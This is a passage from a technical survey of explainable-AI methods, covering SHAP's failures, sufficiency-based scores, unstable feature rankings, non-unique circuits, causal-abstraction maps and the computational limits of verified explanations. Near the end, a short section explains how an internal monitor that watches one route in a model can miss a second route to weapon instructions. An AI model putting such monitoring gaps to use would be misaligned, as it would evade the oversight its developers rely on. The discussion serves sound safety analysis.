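| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP values (marginal) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchors rule that holds less than 100% of the time | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchors rule that always holds | | Decision trees of any depth |

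SHAP fails for trees of unlimited depth because such a tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny region. The rest of the tree can then produce whatever SHAP values are needed without affecting the predictions for the sampled inputs. That failure is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, in which gradients succeed. A gradient is reliable close enough to x, but the user doesn't know how close that is without a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

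The last row supports the researchers who want proofs, because a rule without exceptions gives the user some information even about a very complicated model. For the other methods, the table suggests that a developer could supply further information with the scores, such as a proven limit on how quickly the model's gradient changes. The theorem assumes that the user knows only the type of model, so it leaves open whether training tends to produce models simple enough for attributions to work. Measuring how quickly the gradients of deployed models change would help answer that question.

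Defenders of SHAP also have a positive theorem. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard features with a low average. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that this can go wrong and how to repair it. Suppose two signals are always equal in the data, and each is on half of the time. A model gives these outputs:

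| x₁ | x₂ | Output | In the data? | SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | No | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 1/2 |

The contributions of x₁ at both (0,0) and (1,1) are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. An auditor who checked only real cases would conclude that the model ignores x₁, but switching x₁ off at (1,1) changes the output from 1 to 2.

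Including combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data fixes this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's marginal SHAP value is 0 for every combination of the values that the features take separately, the model ignores that feature on all of those combinations. They proved a similar result for SHAP values that are small on average. In practice, a user only has to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values, even if its estimates are inaccurate. A user can therefore soundly conclude from SHAP whether a model uses a feature at all, but not how the model's output would change if one applicant's income rose.

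### The highest score for an irrelevant feature

Researchers who favour logical proofs have a different objection, which is that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. These researchers call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

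*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a small decision tree as an example. It reads four yes/no signals and outputs 1 only if x₁ is off and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is on. When all four are off, the output is 0, and it remains 0 whether x₁ is on or off, as long as x₂, x₃ and x₄ stay off. If any of those three is free to change, switching it on can change the output to 1. The only minimal sufficient explanation is therefore {x₂, x₃, x₄}, and x₁ is irrelevant.

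To calculate the Shapley value of x₁, let absent signals be on or off at random with equal probability:

| Other signals held off | Average output with x₁ free | Average output with x₁ off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| Any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x₁ is equally likely to enter first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the four changes, 11/64, or about 0.17. The other three signals score about −0.12 each. The scores add up to −3/16, as completeness requires, but x₁, the only irrelevant signal, has the largest score in absolute value.

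Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 rules that can be written for four yes/no signals, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. Each rule has 16 inputs, which gives about a million cases. They emphasise the share of rules with a problem for at least one input. The share of cases, which follows from their counts, is much lower:

| Problem | Share of rules affected | Share of cases affected |
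|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that misleading cases also exist for larger rules, with any number of features above a very small minimum. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proved this for the worst problem in the table, with four or more features. But these proofs use specially constructed rules, and most of the rules in the count look nothing like what a network learns from data, so experiments are needed to measure how often irrelevant features come first in trained models.

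Models that output numbers can have the same fault. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree with two yes/no features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is on. If x₁ is off, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ is on and −1/2 when x₂ is off. When both are on, x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of x₂ is 1/4. The paper also reports continuous models with the same fault, so requiring the output to change gradually doesn't remove it.

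### Scores built on sufficiency

The critics' solution keeps Shapley's formula and changes the game. A group of features now earns

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) compares this to voting power. A voter matters if a group wins with that voter and loses without them, and a feature matters if adding it makes a group of features sufficient. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed several alternative games and properties that such games should have. Létoffé and colleagues adopt this one because an irrelevant feature always scores 0 and a relevant one never does.

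In the tree with four signals, a group is sufficient exactly when it contains x₂, x₃ and x₄, so each of them scores 1/3 and x₁ scores 0. For the gas alarm with all signals on, the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the ordinary Shapley values when absent signals are off. The points system 2/3·x₁ + 1/6·x₂ + 1/6·x₃ has the same ordinary scores as the alarm, but its corrected scores are 1/3 each if any change in the total counts as a change in the prediction.

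These scores satisfy Shapley's axioms for the new game, but they add up to 1 instead of to the change in the model's output. A user can't use them to divide an insurance premium among its causes or to tell whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

These scores are also hard to compute exactly. The tool nuSHAP estimates them by sampling groups of features. For complicated models, it checks only that no input in a given sample contradicts the claim that a group is sufficient, so the logical guarantee doesn't extend beyond that sample. As with conditional Shapley values, sparse data can give every feature the same score.

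Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the inputs that SHAP had generated. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a flower dataset. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the flower data, although rankings of only four features often agree by chance. Low agreement also isn't evidence of which ranking is wrong, because the two scores measure different things.

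### Whether relevance is the right standard

Defenders base their reply on that difference. In the tree with four signals, switching x₁ off doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8 when nothing else is known. The Shapley value correctly reflects this fact about the model, but the fact does not explain why the output was 0. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves a different limit on attributions, likewise says that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model.

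Logical relevance also depends on choices such as which inputs count as possible. For example, a machine might run when its switch is on, unless a sensor sends one particular error code out of a million possible codes. With the switch on and a normal code, a sufficient explanation has to include both features, so the corrected scores are 1/2 each. If every code is equally likely, the sensor's ordinary Shapley value is less than one in a million. An engineer looking for anything that could stop the machine would prefer the corrected scores, while a manager who wants to know what usually determines whether it runs would prefer the Shapley values. If the error code can't occur, the sensor becomes irrelevant and its corrected score falls from 1/2 to 0.

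*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers some objections of this kind. It argues that the conclusions still hold if explanations must be the smallest possible rather than just minimal, and that Shapley values also don't match the features that adversarial examples change. But both replies still depend on whether a feature can fix or change the prediction, the standard that defenders of Shapley values dispute.

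The objection does succeed against a common way of reading SHAP charts that treats the top features as the reasons for a particular prediction. Létoffé and colleagues go further and say researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Whether a publication needs reassessment depends on what its researchers inferred from the scores. If they treated a high score as proof that a feature determined the result, they should check that conclusion with a sufficiency test. If they only wanted to know how far each feature moved the output from its average, the logical counterexamples don't affect their conclusions.

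To compare the two scores on a practical task, researchers could plant known faults in realistic models, give some engineers the ordinary scores and others the corrected ones, and count how many faults each group finds. They would have to choose the faults in advance and include both rare failures, like the error code, and common ones, because each score has an obvious advantage on one kind.

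## Whether a model has one correct explanation

Ordinary and corrected Shapley scores can rank the same features differently because they measure different things. Even when researchers agree on what an explanation should show and how to test it, several explanations may pass. This is harmless if all of them can be true together, like the alarm's two minimal sufficient explanations. But if they contradict one another, an engineer may act on a wrong one. Researchers have found such conflicts among feature rankings, circuits and proposed descriptions of the algorithms that networks carry out.

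### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

A lender's data may include both income and the ratio of debts to income, which are strongly correlated. Either can partly stand in for the other, so two equally accurate models may rely on them to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, proves that no single ranking can then do everything a user might want. Write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as the average size of its SHAP values. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

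- It is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It has retraining stability if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is a full ranking if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which here means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model f has φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another model g has φₖ(g) > φⱼ(g). A full ranking has to put one of the two features above the other. If it puts j above k and is stable, it keeps that order for g, where k has the higher score, so it is not faithful to g. If it puts k above j, it is not faithful to f for the same reason.

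The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so it matters when the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds if the data make two features interchangeable, training is random, and training treats the two alike, because each order of the two features then has a probability of 1/2. They acknowledge that the step that rules out exact ties is informal. Correlation alone is not enough. In data from the lending company Lending Club, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, and the researchers found no instability.

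The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Their results about the size of the problem need further assumptions. For example, they derive that in boosted trees, the feature chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of its correlated partner, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but in an experiment with single-split trees, the models used the first feature only 2.0 times as often as its partner. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real software. It did expose two contradictions in an early version of the assumptions, which would have made it possible to prove any statement.

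### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each and changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

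However, a dataset is counted if it has just one unstable pair, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is close to 10%. But a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of counting at least one would be 79%. The survey shows that many datasets contain at least one unreliable comparison, but not that two-thirds of SHAP rankings are useless.

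One dataset contains 30 measurements of cells from breast tumours. Two of them, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and across 50 models their order flipped 48% of the time, close to chance. When the researchers kept the training and test data fixed and changed only the seed, 23% of the 435 pairs of measurements were unstable. In small neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. Sampling error in the SHAP estimates explains little of that, since repeating the estimates for one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

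A developer can make the ranking repeatable by removing the randomness from training, but the ambiguity remains because the ranking can still change when new data arrive. With all other randomness switched off, training on different 80% samples of the breast-cancer data still left 45 pairs unstable.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train M models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when the data don't separate two features. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average importance, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. The standard deviation of the averaged gap is σ/√M. To keep the chance of getting the order wrong below 5%, Δ has to be at least 1.645 times as large, so

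M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, Δ is only about 0.15σ, which requires about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still flipped 30% of the time. The researchers report no flips for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they probably had only one such average to examine.

Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers use an ordinary significance test to decide which gaps to treat as ties. A tie means that the models trained so far don't show which average is larger, though training more might.

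Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors that almost always agree, and half of all training runs produce a model that relies on sensor A, while the other half produce one that relies on sensor B. The averaged ranking ties the two sensors, which is the right answer for a scientist who wants to know which reading predicts overheating. But if the installed model relies on A, an engineer needs to know that a failure of A would disable it, and the tie hides this. Caraker and colleagues recognise this distinction and suggest that someone debugging a deployed model should report that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

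A SHAP-based audit for discrimination can give the same result every time on a deployed model, because the model is fixed, so calling such audits a coin flip goes too far. The result may change after retraining because the model has changed, which is a reason to audit the new model. The theorem is an argument against a lender relying on an old audit after retraining its model, or treating one model's ranking as a fact about borrowers.

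### Many circuits in one small network

A single fixed network can also have several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one yes/no input, X, and two internal components, A and B, that both copy it. The output is A OR B. If a researcher keeps either component and freezes the other at 0, the output still always equals X, so {A} and {B} are both faithful circuits by this test. Each has one component, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, and neither does any other rule that treats A and B alike.

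More demanding tests help narrow the choice. If the researcher sets B to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {A} excludes B and outputs 0. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out {B} in the same way. Only {A, B} matches the network under all of these interventions, so one answer remains, and it isn't one of the smallest circuits.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network they had trained to compute the XOR of two signals. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could remove every possible combination of parts. They found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers.

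They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many signals are on. The neuron is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The interpretation also has to fit the neurons before and after, which rules out some combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

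Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one of two signals is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on or only the second is on. These give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. They listed 56 such formulas and tested two by hand. They found 159 ways of matching these two to the network's activations with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

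In the same searches on other small networks, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and activations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't bring it down to one.

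These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many of the circuits probably overlap heavily, and a circuit only had to give the right answers to pass, with no further test such as setting B to 1. But the researchers defined the standards in advance and took them from common practice, so someone who finds one circuit that meets them has no reason to assume it is the only one.

### Evidence from language models

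Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but three studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. When the researchers varied the example inputs for the same task, the search found circuits with different parts. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the researchers regard them as versions of one mechanism.

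*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied what happens when someone submits a circuit as evidence but another analyst could defensibly have made different choices. Its circuits, by contrast, were not functionally interchangeable. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers have to measure whether two circuits do the same thing rather than assume the answer.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) avoided the impossible search by testing every subset of a small group of neurons that an analysis had already identified. It used pretrained language models from three families and questions in ordinary language. Alternative sets of neurons sufficient for the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. This complicates safety work, since uncertain answers are often the ones that most need an explanation.

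### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction is supposed to be a stricter test than matching outputs, because swapping activations has to change the network's output in the way the algorithm predicts. But the result depends on how the researcher maps the algorithm's variables to the activations.

The small AND network from the section on internal mechanisms shows why. It scored only 81.25% when each of its two units had to stand for one signal. But each unit is a weighted sum of both signals, so we can calculate x₁ and x₂ from the two units if we know the weights. If we swap the recovered value of x₁ instead of the first unit, the network enters a state that a real input would produce, and the accuracy rises to 100%. This seems fair, because the network carries both signals and only mixes them.

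A reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates in this way is called an alignment map. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

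- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that the activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and store the intermediate values as the new coordinates. After a swap, the map converts the coordinates back into activations that make the network give the required output. When the map runs the algorithm in this way, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

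Sutter and colleagues also showed that software can learn such maps in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task. The theorem's fifth condition was therefore unnecessary in this experiment.

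Some findings that had seemed meaningful also disappeared with the more complicated maps. In a simpler task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the match with the algorithm was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network did the comparison. With non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer.

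### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most powerful non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. The linear score therefore seems to reflect something about the model. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself have learned part of the task.

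Whether linearity is a reasonable assumption depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear representations. But when the paper came out, nobody had found a causal variable represented non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. Some neuroscientists worry instead that allowing arbitrary linear maps may already be too permissive. The strictest option requires each variable to have its own neurons, but *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers typically consider this too strong an assumption for deep networks.

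Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Testing the map on new kinds of input helps, since their non-linear maps did badly on sentences with names that weren't in the training examples. Checking that a network with random parameters scores worse also helps.

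### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. On a practical view, a researcher can use any explanation that correctly predicts what the network will do, including after someone intervenes on it.

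Accepting an explanation on practical grounds works as long as the competing explanations agree on every intervention that matters. The circuits {A} and {B} give identical answers for every ordinary input, but if an engineer disables A, {A} predicts that the behaviour will disappear, while {B} correctly predicts that nothing will change. If the engineer disables B instead, {A} gives the correct prediction and {B} the wrong one, so neither circuit is a safe guide to editing the network. An explanation accepted on practical grounds therefore needs a list of the interventions it has been tested on.

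### Testing whether two explanations are equivalent

Some alternative explanations may be the same explanation worded differently or located in different parts of the model. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two models work the same way without first describing how either works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

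Their algorithm, Congruity, compares models h₁ and h₂ as follows:

1. It makes a variant of h₁ by changing parts that don't belong to the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
2. It checks whether the activations of h₁ are more similar to those of the variant than to those of h₂.
3. It does the same for h₂, and repeats the whole procedure with new variants.

If both models have the same interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

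Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose workings they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models of each. Pairs of models had high scores if they shared an algorithm and low scores otherwise. The sorting methods averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 with the counting methods, so the score was also higher for algorithms that were more alike.

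They then compared Pythia models with GPT-2, an older family from OpenAI, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that each family uses its own circuit. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers don't know why.

Congruity could show that many of the circuits in a large model amount to one explanation. But making variants requires knowing which parts of the model lie outside the circuit, and the choice of circuit is also in doubt. Congruity measures similarity by how well a linear function converts one model's activations into the other's, so it relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question. A high score doesn't show what the shared interpretation is. The approach is more useful for applying an existing explanation to a second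 model than for deciding which explanation of the first was right.

### Which safety uses need every explanation

For many purposes, one true statement about a model is enough, even if other explanations exist. The researchers who swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays showed that the networks relied on them, which was a real fault even if the networks could reach the same predictions in other ways. A compact proof of a model's accuracy also remains valid if a completely different explanation would give an equally good bound.

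Other uses involve a claim that something is absent, such as "the model doesn't use the applicant's sex" or "this behaviour can't occur while this part is inactive". For these claims, an explanation can be true but dangerously incomplete.

| Use | Claim the user needs | Is one true explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fault | The model relies on the wrong thing in these cases | Yes |
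| Certifying one decision | These features fix the prediction within a stated range | Yes |
| Proving a minimum accuracy | The model is right at least this often | Yes |
| Clearing a model of using a feature | Nothing in the model depends on it | No, the search has to be exhaustive |
| Removing a dangerous behaviour | No remaining part can produce it | No, all routes have to be known |
| Monitoring a model from the inside | Every route passes through the monitored part | No, all routes have to be known |
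| Naming the most important risk factor | The order survives retraining | No, it takes many models and may end in a tie |

Suppose a model can produce instructions for a weapon by two routes, A and B, and a monitor watches only A. A proof could establish that A is enough to produce the instructions, but the monitor would still miss every case in which only B is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists this as a practical limit of current methods. An analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss the others, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway is sufficient or one of several that work together.

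In most of these cases, the user needs an exhaustive list more than a unique explanation. Formal methods can produce one for a small model, as they did for the alarm. No existing method can confirm that a search has found every circuit in a large model, so a claim that a circuit is absent needs other evidence, such as tests in which people try to produce the behaviour.

If several circuits pass the same test, a developer who wants a licence could submit the most reassuring one without stating anything false. *Explanation Multiplicity* warns that analysts can use this kind of flexibility to manufacture a claim that an explanation is stable. A regulator could limit this by requiring the developer to choose the method, example inputs and test before seeing any results, and by asking a second team to repeat the analysis with different but reasonable choices.

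## Whether proofs can reach models of the size in use

A verifier can prove that explanations of small networks are correct, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can do so quickly for every network. The largest network that researchers have explained with the methods below has about 17 million parameters. It takes very small images as input, and the verifier left many of their pixels unresolved.

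### Why checking one explanation is hard

A satisfiability problem is the task of deciding whether any setting of some yes/no variables makes a formula true, such as (a OR b) AND (c OR NOT a). Checking a proposed setting is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds a satisfying setting for every formula that has one in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. Most researchers assume that no such method exists, which is written P ≠ NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

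A small network can compute any such formula. As in the alarm network, 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) equals 1 if a or b is on and 0 otherwise. One ReLU can compute each part of the formula this way, and the last layer can output "yes" if every part equals 1. If the network outputs "no" for some input, the empty set is a sufficient explanation of that "no" exactly when no input produces a "yes", which means that the formula can never be true. A program that could always check in polynomial time whether an explanation is sufficient would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

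Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder still. It requires deciding whether some set of at most k features fixes the prediction for every setting of the others, so each step of a search over sets involves a hard check. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-2-P"), meaning it is as hard as any problem with this two-layer form. Researchers widely believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are strictly harder than those in NP. Under a slightly stronger assumption, even an instant verifier wouldn't make the search quick, because the search might need too many queries. The remove-and-verify algorithm avoids this by finding a minimal explanation instead of the smallest one, which takes only one check per feature.

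Barceló and colleagues classified four questions for models with yes/no features. In the table, "quick" means polynomial time.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the prediction? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient explanation? | Quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
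| With some features held, how many inputs get a "yes"? | #P-complete | Quick | #P-complete |

If P ≠ NP, only the entries marked "quick" have polynomial-time algorithms. (coNP is the counterpart of NP for claims that a single counterexample refutes, and #P contains the matching counting problems.) Linear models avoid the first three difficulties because the effects of their features add up, as in the additive models described earlier. A program can check an explanation of a decision tree by looking at each leaf that the held features still allow, but finding the smallest explanation remains hard. The last row concerns exact counts, so an auditor can still estimate a share by sampling.

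Linear models lose their advantage when a claim has to cover every prediction at once. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that checking whether one set of features fixes the output for all inputs is coNP-hard even for linear models. The check is hard because it requires finding out whether any combination of weights falls in a narrow gap next to the decision threshold.

Checking whether a circuit matches its network is hard for the same reason. An empty circuit that always outputs "no" matches the network built from a formula on every input exactly when the formula can never be true, so a quick way to check circuits would also contradict P ≠ NP. Finding circuits can be hard too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that, under the same kind of assumption, even approximate answers to some basic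 circuit-finding questions are infeasible to compute for ordinary networks in the worst case.

All of these theorems concern the hardest networks of each type, and the networks that training produces may be easier. The theorems also rule out only polynomial-time algorithms and don't show that the time has to double with every added neuron. Only experiments can show how large a trained network a given method can handle.

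### Merging neurons that behave alike

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink the network before they run the verifier. Within a small region of inputs, many neurons behave almost identically, for instance because their outputs all stay close to 1. The program merges such neurons and records the largest error this could cause, so the smaller network outputs a range of scores for each class instead of a single score. If the lowest score in the predicted class's range is above the highest score in every other range, the explanation is also sufficient for the original network.

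A simplified example in the paper has three features and two classes. With two features held fixed, the merged network gives the predicted class a score between 31 and 59 and the other class a score between 12 and 28. These ranges do not overlap, which proves that the two features are enough to determine the prediction. With only one feature held fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap. The program then looks for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the original still predicts the same class, the merging was too coarse, and the program splits some of the merged neurons. In this example, splitting them narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that one feature is enough.

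The experiments started with 10% of the neurons and added 10% at each step. This reduced the average time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets. For digits, the method took 122 seconds per image. SIS, which relies on sampling and offers no proof, took 323 seconds, and only 22% of its explanations were sufficient.

Merging weakens the guarantees very little. A user who stops the program early gets an explanation that is sufficient but longer than necessary. The theorem that the final explanation is minimal assumes that the verifier settles every query on the full network. Verifiers that rely on approximate bounds often fail to do this.

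### Leaving hard pixels unresolved

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FAVEX, an algorithm that first tries to free a whole group of pixels at once and halves the group if that fails. Once it reaches a single pixel that it can't free, it tests the rest one at a time. It also looks for each new counterexample close to its best previous attempt, changing only the pixel under test. On road signs, for a network with 100 ReLUs, these and other shortcuts cut the time from 477 seconds to 30, and the explanations stayed the same size.

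Shortcuts weren't enough for a network with 230,000 ReLUs. The verifier often reached its 60-second limit per query, and when that happens, the usual algorithm keeps the pixel in the explanation. Each image took between four and seven hours. The verifier found no counterexamples, so the results didn't show whether any pixel in the explanation was needed.

FAVEX therefore puts unresolved pixels in a separate "unknown" group and lets them vary in later tests. Counterexamples are easier to find when more pixels can change, and the time per digit fell from about four hours to 74 minutes. The explanations contained 457 pixels on average, and the verifier found counterexamples for 207 of them. The prediction provably stays the same if all 457 keep their values. But a counterexample no longer proves that a pixel is needed, because changing the unknown pixels alone might have altered the prediction.

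### Freeing many pixels with one bound

Testing pixels separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsafe, because some pixels, like the alarm's x₂ and x₃, can each vary alone but not together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) searches for groups of pixels that can safely be freed together. For each rival class, it calculates a linear upper limit on the rival's lead over the predicted class. Because this limit is linear, the worst effects of separate pixels on it can be added up.

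Suppose that the predicted class has 10 points to spare against rival A and 20 against rival B. The most that each pixel could cost is:

| Pixel | Cost against A | Cost against B | Larger share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program frees pixel 3 first because it uses the smallest share of either margin, and then frees pixel 1. Together they use 5 of the 10 points in the margin against A and 11 of the 20 in the other margin. Freeing pixel 2 as well would use 12 points against A, which is more than the 10 available, so that pixel stays in the explanation.

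Linear bounds are loose when many pixels can change at once. FAME therefore caps how many further pixels may change, frees a group, recalculates the bounds and repeats. The researchers tested this on a small ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round freed about 6 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476.

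The result is minimal only relative to these limits, so a better bound might free more pixels. The paper reports that the complete procedure freed only 241 pixels on average. This is odd, since the procedure's final stage can only add to the freed pixels. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Measured reach

The table gives average results per image. The radius is the largest change to each pixel's brightness, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable.

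| Method | Images | Parameters | Pixels | Radius | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | Digits | 0.4 million | 784 | 0.01 | 2 minutes | Sufficient, and minimal if the verifier settles every query |
| Merging neurons | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 0.001 | 20 minutes | The same |
| Merging neurons | Road signs | 0.6 million | 1,024 | 0.01 | 2.8 hours | The same |
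| FAVEX | Digits | 17 million | 784 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | Sufficient, with 249 of 457 pixels unresolved |
| FAVEX | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 17 million | 1,024 | 0.06 | 109 minutes | Sufficient, with 266 of 733 pixels unresolved |
| FAME | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 million | 1,024 | 0.008 | 32 minutes | Sufficient, and minimal only relative to loose bounds |

The results for the largest network are averages over just three images. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The road-sign network has a seventh as many parameters as the photograph network, which has 4.2 million, but its explanations took almost nine times as long, probably in part because the radius was ten times as large. De Palma and colleagues think the number of neurons that can behave non-linearly matters more.

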